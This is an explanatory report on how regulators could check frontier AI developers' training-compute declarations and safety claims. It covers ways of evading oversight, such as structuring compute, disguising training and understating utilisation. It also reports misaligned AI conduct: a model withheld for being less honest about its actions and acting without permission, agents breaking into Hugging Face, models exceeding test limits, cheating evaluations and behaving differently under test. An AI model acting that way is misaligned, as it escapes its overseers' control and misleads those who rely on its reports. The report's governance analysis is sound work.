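*Utilisation* is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), says it is usually between 20 and 60 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The study puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at close to 10¹⁵ FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

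A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which California's law starts to apply, would take about 289 days on 10,000 of these chips, or 58 days on 50,000. The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, so the same clusters would reach it in about 29 days and six days.

The two estimates can expose a false report when they disagree. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. The formula based on the model gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives about 6 per cent more. At the speed assumed above, the chips would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If records showed that they were used on the model for 130 days, a checker would have good reason to ask what else they were used for.

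### Why honest estimates differ

Recomputation is one reason an honest report can give fewer operations than the chips performed. To save memory, chips can discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the work from six operations per parameter for each token to eight, which is a third more. The Commission lets developers leave out this extra work, so if a developer honestly declares 10²⁶ FLOP, its chips may have performed 1.33 × 10²⁶.

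Developers may also disagree about what to count. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that has a model write 100 practice texts and trains on the best ten should count the computation behind all 100, unless the texts are publicly accessible. The guidelines exclude failed experiments. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, so a checker who put the full number into the formula would get a total that is far too high. Chips also run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the checker has to know which the developer used.

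The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. So a developer could report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues cite research in which the two estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs. A gap of 20 per cent is therefore weak evidence of lying, but a fivefold gap would need an explanation.

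A dishonest developer has the most room to misreport utilisation. At peak speed, 10,000 chips would perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 289 days. At 20 per cent utilisation they would perform 5 × 10²⁵, and at 60 per cent 1.5 × 10²⁶. A developer that reported 20 per cent when the true figure was 60 could therefore hide 10²⁶ operations, equal to an entire training run of the size California regulates.

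### Records from cloud providers and chip sellers

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can serve as a third-party source, because it has records of how many chips were rented, of what type and for how long. The regulator multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and the rental time to get the most computation they could have performed. For example, 10,000 H100s could perform at most about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 50 days, even with 8-bit numbers. The invoice would be enough to show that those chips didn't complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time, without the developer revealing anything about its model.

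A developer could hide the full size of a training run by renting from several providers, each of which sees only part of the run. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) calls this compute structuring. A regulator with every provider's records could add them up, but only if it recognised that the customers were the same company or were working together.

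A developer that owns its data centres has no independent provider to report on its computing use. The chip seller's records show how many chips the developer bought, but not how it used them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) discusses a proposed registry in which owners would have to report every chip they held, transferred or retired. Older chips that were never registered would weaken the registry, because a developer could add them to a cluster of registered ones.

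Cloud providers already need records of computing use to bill their customers, but using them to verify training reports is mostly a proposal. From October 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report their own training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the federal government.

### Receipts signed by the hardware

A chip could also produce its own record. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor would use a secret key to sign statements about the chip's work. Anyone with the matching public key could confirm that a statement came from that device and that nobody had altered it. Devices could combine their records into a single claim, for example that a model took less than a given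 number of FLOP, without revealing the exact number or the model's design.

If someone opened the case, the device would erase its key and could no longer sign anything. But an attacker who copied the key first could produce false receipts that looked genuine. The checker also has to trust whoever made the device. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that security features inside chips still pose severe problems, and owners may have to replace chips that aren't secure enough.

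Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Existing chips offer a more limited feature called confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is using it. As of April 2025, it did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, which include all large training runs.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would place the recorder on the cables that enter and leave the data centre. It would store a *hash* of all the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original data. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hash. The aim is to stop a developer from secretly sending out the results of undisclosed work. The researchers estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing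 a small team of engineers for a few months. The method covers only the cables it taps, so guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying out a hard drive.

### Re-running random segments

A checker could test the developer's log by repeating some of the work. Repeating all of it would cost as much as the original run. Nor can the checker start afresh and compare the finished models, because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs from different random starting points produce different models. The checker needs saved copies from along the way:

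1. During training, the developer saves the state of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings it used in between.
2. It publishes a hash of each saved copy, so that it can't swap the copy later.
3. The checker then picks some of the intervals at random.
4. For each one, the checker loads the copy from the start, repeats the training and compares the result with the copy from the end.

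Re-running a computation on a different chip won't give exactly the same results, because chips round numbers and order additions differently. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much honest re-runs differ across chips and rejected only larger differences. None of the cheating methods they tried succeeded, including skipping data and using less precise arithmetic. Checking added 14.3 per cent to the computation.

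The method was tested on further training of existing models, which is much smaller than training a frontier model from scratch. It was also designed for customers who hire a contractor to train a model. The customer writes the instructions and can see whether the contractor followed them, whereas a developer reporting to a regulator writes its own instructions. The people who repeat the training also need the data. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes repeating the training inside secure hardware, which could help a developer keep its model secret.

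If 5 per cent of the segments are false, a checker who re-runs 60 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If only 1 per cent are false, the checker needs 299 re-runs for the same chance. The total number of segments hardly affects these figures. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has 10,000 equal segments, re-running 60 takes 0.6 per cent of the original computation, which would still occupy 1,000 H100s for about 17 days.

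Honest segments can also fail. Su and colleagues found that, with a fixed training set-up, their test rejected honest work less than 0.5 per cent of the time. If it wrongly rejected one segment in 200, 60 re-runs would produce at least one false alarm in about a quarter of honest training runs. A regulator should therefore treat a single failure as a reason to re-run the segment and check the ones next to it.

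Re-runs can't reveal chips that were never declared. Suppose the developer declares a run on 10,000 chips and secretly trains another model on 10,000 more. All 60 re-runs would pass, and so would a re-run of every segment in the log, because everything in the log is true.

### Telling training from other work

Many AI chips are used only for *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. A developer might declare that a building does only inference and secretly train a model there. Training produces a distinctive pattern of power use, because the chips repeatedly run the model, work backwards through it and update its parameters.

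Four studies in 2026 tried to detect training in this way. Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, such as power, temperature and memory use. These are free to collect, but the operator's software could replace them with readings from a day without cheating. Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping their own probe around a chip's power cables. Fitting a probe to every chip would be a large job, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied whether one power meter for a whole building would be enough. Kimpson, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a single chip to test a detector that needs no examples of cheating.

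| Study | Tested on | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip | 98.2% of workloads classified correctly | As low as 43% on the best-disguised work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 chip | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% on the best disguise, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centres | At least 96% of undisguised training detected, with 1% false alarms | No measurements from a real data centre |
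| Kimpson | One H200 chip | All 188 hidden training episodes detected | The operator can corrupt the detector without anyone noticing |

The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried for disguising training slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. At the upper end, the 58-day run would take more than six months. The disguise that worked best against the building's meter hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to train the model equally well.

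Kimpson's detector first learns what the declared work looks like, then raises an alarm at anything else, so it is vulnerable while it is learning. When he mixed 90 seconds of training into about 28 minutes of recordings of permitted work, the detector missed one kind of hidden training entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still detected ordinary training, so testing it with that would not have revealed the problem. To prevent this, the checker would need to control what the chips run during those recordings.

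False alarms would also add up in a large data centre. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single chip. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 an hour. A large run uses thousands of chips together, so a checker could probably ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many chips triggered alarms at the same time.

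Even a perfect detector of training would not measure everything a developer has to report. When a model generates training text for another model, the chips are running inference, and the detector should classify the work as inference, but the Commission may still count it as training computation.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting combines these methods to check that a data centre's declared workloads add up to what its chips could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure in which the operator logs what every chip did and the checker tests the log, for example by re-running parts of it. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run.

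Say a data centre has 50,000 H100s and the checker examines 90 days, or 4.5 million chip-days. The log contains:

- 3.6 million chip-days answering users' requests
- 600,000 on a declared training run
- 100,000 on repairs
- 200,000 with no explanation.

At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could perform 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the unexplained time, which is below the EU threshold. At 60 per cent, they could perform 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above it. The checker should therefore assume the highest utilisation that the chips could plausibly achieve, whatever the operator claims. Baker and colleagues list estimating that maximum as an unsolved research problem.

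A much larger run would be harder to hide. Even at 60 per cent utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.9 million chip-days. The operator could fit some of these into the unexplained time, but would have to record the other 1.7 million as work for users, making almost half of the entries for that work false. If re-running a false entry always exposed it, re-running five of these entries at random would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. Accounting is therefore more useful for ruling out a very large run than for deciding whether a developer has just crossed a threshold.

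A developer could also use the innocent reasons for differences between estimates to hide extra computation. On a declared run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer that falsely claimed full recomputation could explain away another 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than three times the EU threshold. Re-running a few segments with the developer's code should show whether the recomputation was real, but a developer could write wasteful code to justify a high total. Baker and colleagues call for better tests to detect code and data designed to give misleading results when re-run.

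The checker also needs somewhere to repeat the work. Two rival countries checking each other would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak their models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A national regulator checking a domestic company might find this easier, since it could work on the company's premises.

### Chips that nobody declared

All these methods start with a list of chips, which may be incomplete. If each chip runs at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, about 800 hidden chips could pass the EU threshold in a year, and about 8,000 could reach 10²⁶ FLOP. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a developer could also do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and use the results in a large run on chips that inspectors monitor.

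Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced chips, so there are fewer places to watch. Inspectors could visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, but owners have to let the inspectors in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require inspectors to monitor chip use continuously at declared sites. Inspectors would still miss chips that smugglers diverted before the count began.

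A hidden cluster also needs people to build and run it. Baker and colleagues suggest rewarding and protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using intelligence agencies. Governments could start using these methods sooner than they could fit new devices to chips. How well the methods work depends on how many people know about the cluster and how loyal those people are.

The table compares the main methods.

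| Method | What it can prove | What the developer reveals | How it could fail | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and sales records | The most computation the recorded chips could have done | Number and type of chips, and rental dates | Rentals under several names; chips missing from the records | Kept for business; regulatory use mostly proposed |
| Signed hardware receipts | What the equipped chips did | Possibly only that the total is below a limit | Stolen keys, flawed devices, unequipped chips | Proposed |
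| Re-running segments | That sampled entries in the log are true | Saved models, code and data, at least to secure hardware | Too few samples; code written to fool the test | Demonstrated on smaller training jobs |
| Workload classification | Whether monitored chips are training | Power use or similar readings | Disguised training, false readings | Demonstrated on real chips; simulated for whole buildings |
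| Compute accounting | That declared chips had too little spare time for a large hidden run | A log of all work, plus access to test it | Understated utilisation, false log entries | Proposed, with parts demonstrated |
| Counting chips on site | How many chips are at a declared site | Access to the building | Secret sites | Possible with existing technology |

### Before, during and after a run

Before a training run, a developer can calculate how much computation the run will need from the planned number of parameters and tokens. Erben and colleagues propose that the developer notify the regulator when it commits resources to the main training run. At that point the checker can examine only a plan, but has time to install meters and agree on which records the developer will keep. If the developer waits until the model passes the threshold, the checker has much less time. A cluster of 50,000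 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the sixth day, and if the developer took another two weeks to report it, the run would have reached about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Some evidence, such as readings of the chips' current, has to be collected during the run because it can't be recovered later. The developer also has to publish the hashes of its saved models as it goes. If it waits until an investigation begins, it could alter the files first and then produce hashes that match the altered versions.

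After a declared training run ends, a checker can reconstruct its size from invoices, logs and saved models. Checking the developer's claim about the run's total computation can therefore safely wait, as long as the law requires the developer to keep those records and someone outside the company holds the invoices and hashes. If the total is wrong, the regulator can correct it and impose any duties the developer avoided, but it can't undo harm the model has already done.

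Checking a claim that no forbidden run is under way can't be delayed in the same way, because a finished model is a file that can be copied. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. An inspector who proves a year later that the run broke a limit may have no way of knowing how many copies exist. Quarterly visits could be too rare, because 50,000 chips could start and finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP between two visits.

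The EU and California thresholds trigger duties but don't limit the size of a training run, so prompt notice and a later check of the total may be enough to decide whether those duties apply. Under a treaty that banned runs above a certain size, inspectors would need to count the chips and install the meters before training began.

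## Should AI safety claims be checked before training, before release or afterwards?

After a training run has ended, a regulator can often work out how much computation it used. A developer's claim that its model is safe is much harder to check, and the right time to check it depends on exactly what the developer is claiming.

### Procedures and behaviour

Some safety claims are about procedure, for example that a developer ran a certain test before releasing a model, or that its monitoring system was on throughout March. An auditor can check these against logs and dates. Other claims are about the model's behaviour, for example that it will not act outside its instructions. These are harder to verify because they cover situations that nobody has tested.

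Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 tasks and it never exceeds its instructions. A model that exceeds its instructions in 0.3 per cent of tasks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing this test. If users gave that model a million tasks a day, it would exceed its instructions about 3,000 times a day. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the tester would need about three million tasks without a violation.

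Even then, the test tasks might not resemble real ones. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test's specific settings.

A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because a few clear violations prove that a model sometimes exceeds its instructions, and no number of clean results can rule that out. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission.

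### Applying the lessons of spending and regulation

How a developer releases a model partly determines how much a later correction can undo. If people can use the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off but can't undo what the model has already done. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and a regulator can't withdraw the model.

The developer may also be unable to pay for the harm. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. A safeguard that removed this risk would save society $10 billion on average, but would save the developer only $1 billion in expected damages. If the safeguard cost $3 billion, the threat of liability would not be enough to make the developer adopt it.

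Some kinds of false claim are easier to detect than others. If a company falsely claims to have run a test, there is a gap in its records, and several employees probably know about it. A false claim about how a model behaves may be discovered only when the model harms someone who notices and can trace the cause.

The checker then has to weigh the accuracy of the check against the cost of delay. If a check before release caught half of the dangerous models in this example, it would save $5 billion per release on average and be worth any delay that cost less. But if the chance of disaster were one in 100,000, the same check would save only $50 million. Nobody has measured this probability, and people who disagree about prior approval often disagree about how high it is.

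Delay costs developers revenue and deprives users of any benefits the model would have brought. OpenAI says that pausing training of its most capable models this autumn put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. The company didn't know whether its rivals were applying comparable standards.

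| When | What a checker can examine | What remains unknown | Harm the check could still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plans, containment, monitoring and the record of earlier models | How the new model will behave | Harm during training, testing and use |
| Before release | The finished model and its test results | Its behaviour in situations nobody tested | Harm from public use |
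| After release | Records of real use, incidents and the company's decisions | Harm that nobody noticed | Harm from continued use and from later models |

### Safety cases before training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a *safety case* as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The aviation and nuclear power industries both use safety cases. In AI, a developer might claim that a model in training cannot reach the internet. To support this, it would describe the network, report the results of attempts to get out, and explain what would limit the damage if the model got out anyway. A reviewer could then challenge each step separately. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers could use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

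In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier *reinforcement learning* run. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. Among other things, OpenAI recommends that developers:

- review training tasks so that models aren't rewarded for cheating
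- track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits that would block a run
- store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter
- run live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

Most of these are procedures, so an outsider could verify them before the run continues. An auditor could try to alter a stored record, or stage a violation and see whether the run pauses. But the final model doesn't exist yet, so a reviewer has to predict its behaviour from earlier models, and a more capable model may find a gap that earlier ones missed.

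OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. Its guidelines also do not cover what happens after training, including use of the model inside the company or by the public, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. OpenAI's own staff and a board committee oversee these decisions. Committee member Zico Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group. Outsiders know little about when or why. Without an independent reviewer, OpenAI's safety case is still self-attestation, although it is much more detailed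 than a promise to be careful.

### Tests before release

Government institutes in the United States and Britain test some models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The centre had early access, but it seems to have found the flaws while examining the released product. It first thought OpenAI's defences made the flaws harmless, and a tester with a fixed deadline before release might have stopped investigating at that point.

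Private evaluators also test models before release. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. If a model gets the right answer by exploiting a flaw in the test, the evaluator can count that as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out, and each choice gives a different score. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

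Even better tests before release can come too late. Some of the OpenAI agents involved in the intrusion into Hugging Face ran on unreleased models, so a regulator who planned to examine those models just before release would have done so after the harm. Yet many rules focus on release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, covers models the company has deployed externally, and internal models only in some cases.

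Checking the test environment before the agents ran might have prevented the intrusion, if the checker had spotted the weakness. Environments used for outside testing need the same check. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its external testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a test. These tests sometimes use versions with weaker safeguards to find out what a model can do, so a regulator that required more of them would also increase the risk of such incidents.

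Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. Evaluators can make tests more realistic or examine a model's internal workings. They can also compare test results with records of real use, but for a new model those records come mostly after release.

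### Audits, incident reports and lawsuits afterwards

Real use gives the most direct evidence about behaviour, but a yearly audit may collect it too slowly. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a yearly auditor would spend much of her time on models the company had already replaced.

Investigators can come in sooner if the law requires developers to report incidents. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) write in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the Hugging Face intrusion did not trigger California's reporting rule. The rule mainly covers what a model does outside an evaluation, so a developer may not have to tell the state when a model under test breaks into another company's systems.

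The only outside investigation of the intrusion was also narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose more, and California sued OpenAI about four months after the intrusion. That is quick compared with the five years spent pursuing pandemic loans, but suing a developer after a catastrophe would do little for people who had already died.

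### How much confidence an audit supports

An audit's timing matters less if the company can control what the auditor learns. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much trust an audit deserves. The levels range from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous verification that a dishonest company couldn't fool.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
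|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited; relies heavily on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information; less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in one system | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper, with fewer facts taken on trust | Stronger conclusions about the company's systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
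| AAL-4 | Enough for continuous, deception-resistant verification | No significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its staff never use an unreleased model without monitoring. At the lowest level, an auditor might test the monitoring system and accept the developer's word that staff always use it. At the second level, she could interview staff and read internal records. At the highest, she would find out whether the claim was true even if the developer had given her false records.

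Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general. Because risks change quickly, they propose that each finding expire when its assumptions no longer hold. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as management, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. Several of the authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and might gain from more demand for them, but they also acknowledge the limits of current audits in their own field.

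### How much access does an auditor need?

Developers resist giving auditors access to a model's internal workings because it could expose trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues tested how much that access helps. They trained small neural networks to do three auditing jobs and varied the networks' size, how many examples they had and how much of the audited model they could see.

In the first task, auditors had to test whether a simple model treated two groups differently. More examples and larger auditors helped much more than seeing inside the model, because the model's answers already contained the information needed.

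Success at the second job, detecting whether a developer had reported a model's answer to a different question from the one asked, depended on the auditor's access. The researchers scored auditors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only the final answer scored about 0.5, no matter how many examples it had.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. An auditor with access to only the text and word probabilities scored 0.90 after 3,000 examples. With access to a single internal layer as well, an auditor scored 0.92 after only 100 examples and 0.98 after 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing, so a developer could give an auditor most of the benefit of full access without revealing the whole model.

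However, the auditors learned to recognise lies that models had been instructed to tell. On other kinds of lies, the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More training examples often lowered scores on these other kinds further, probably because the auditors learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. A high score on known kinds of lies is therefore poor evidence that an auditor would catch a new kind.

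### Proving that a test took place

Secure hardware can help when developer and auditor don't trust each other. If the auditor hands over her questions, the developer could train the model to answer them. If the developer hands over the model, the auditor could leak it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner can't read. It works as follows:

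1. The developer sends in an encrypted copy of the model, and the auditor sends in her encrypted questions and test program.
2. The sealed environment runs the test. The hardware then signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model and the test.
3. A public log records the statement. Anyone can see the result, but not the model or the questions.
4. When somebody later uses the model, the hardware can confirm that it is the version that took the test.

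This last step prevents a developer from testing a cautious model and selling a reckless one.

The researchers built a working version with a small model of 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary AI chip, and at the measured speeds would take about 15 hours instead of eight minutes. They expect that AI chips with suitable security features could reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal amount. Like signed receipts for computation, the method did not yet work across many chips, and everyone has to trust the manufacturer.

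An attestable audit proves that a given model got a given score on a given test, but not that the test predicts how the model will behave. A model that can distinguish test questions from ordinary use could pass and then behave differently after release, and the hardware would still certify the result.

### What became of the embedded evaluators?

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Altman promised "employee-like access". An evaluator with that access could follow a model from training to release, so the companies wouldn't have to choose a single stage for the check.

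Talks soon turned to who would control publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. It had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but in October the two had still not settled terms for access and reporting.

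On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The table draws on thezvi's account in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees tell it |
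| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of behaviour | Six weeks; cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the team's reports, but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how a removal affects its conclusions and which questions it couldn't assess, so they can distinguish a finding of no problems from a missing result.

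Assessors still have much less access than employees. They cannot read the company's internal messages, and Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

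Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, colleagues who saw the dismissals have a reason to keep quiet.

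OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But thezvi points out that none of the four projects is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors are mostly studying how models behave, which is valuable research but very hard to settle, and none of them has the simpler job of comparing the company's promises with its logs.

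### Should approval be mandatory?

The argument for prior approval is that some harm could not be reversed or compensated for. Critics told CNBC that letting AI companies write their own rules is like letting drug companies sell medicines without clearance. OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. In December, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of capability. They did not say who would enforce this or what role governments would play.

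Such a rule needs a way to tell when a model is about to pass the level. OpenAI favours combining *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. The decision to require a check would then depend on another self-reported claim.

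Opponents of mandatory approval argue that the tests aren't good enough. Suppose five of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches three of them but fails one in ten safe models. The regulator would block three dangerous models and nine or ten safe ones, and would approve the other two dangerous models for sale. Official approval might make customers trust those two more.

A regulator could approve procedures instead of certifying behaviour. Before training or testing begins, it could confirm that the containment and monitoring work. It could then allow release to a small group of users and require evidence from that stage before allowing a wider release, much as a payer releases a grant in instalments. This approach would limit the damage if the model is unsafe, but it would not prove that the model is safe. It would help much less if the developer published the weights, because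 the first release could not be undone.

There may also be too few qualified reviewers. Apollo's project will take two person-years to answer a few questions about one company. If six companies each released four models a year and every release needed a review of that size, the work would require 48 full-time specialists, or 480 to cover ten such topics. Aviation employs far more people than that, but evaluators of advanced AI are mostly small non-profits that compete for staff with the companies they assess. A regulator could start sooner by reviewing only the most capable models at first, but it might miss a dangerous model that scored just below the limit.

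Large companies might also use the rules to keep out competitors. A $20 million review is a small expense for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. A high compute threshold for reviews would protect small firms from that expense. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 50,000 chips for 58 days would cost about $139 million, so a $20 million review would add roughly 14 per cent. Large companies could still influence the standards, however. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, thezvi reports, so they may help write the tests that their rivals have to pass.

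### Auditing the company

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the whole company as well as individual models, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They argue that harm can occur even when a company never releases a model. If auditors had already been reviewing OpenAI's testing arrangements in July, they might have noticed the problem before the intrusion.

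Auditing a company also avoids making every release wait for a separate check, and much of the audit covers procedures that an auditor can verify. Goyal and colleagues report that the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July, would require audits of frontier developers.

Company audits can miss dangerous models, because even a well-run company can build one. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI had followed every rule and monitored every run, and the next model could still do something that nobody had thought to monitor. Brundage and colleagues also warn that audits could become a checkbox exercise, especially if the number of auditors grows faster than their skill. Company audits would therefore need to include tests of important models, which would again be limited by the shortage of specialists and by models that recognise tests.

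### Liability and disclosure

Others would let developers release models without approval, make them disclose what they know, and hold them liable for harm. Shavell's argument about knowledge supports this approach, because developers understand their models better than regulators do. The approach also avoids delaying harmless models, and lets courts judge what a model did instead of predicting what it might do.

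Liability should work reasonably well for ordinary harm. If a model's bad code costs a customer $2 million, the customer will notice, and a large developer can pay. It works less well if the victims can't trace the harm to a model, and worst for a disaster that costs more than the developer is worth. A law could require insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect a model before covering it. But insurers have limited assets too, and would either refuse to cover a $10 trillion loss or be unable to pay for it. Disclosure is also limited, since a developer can only disclose dangers it has found.
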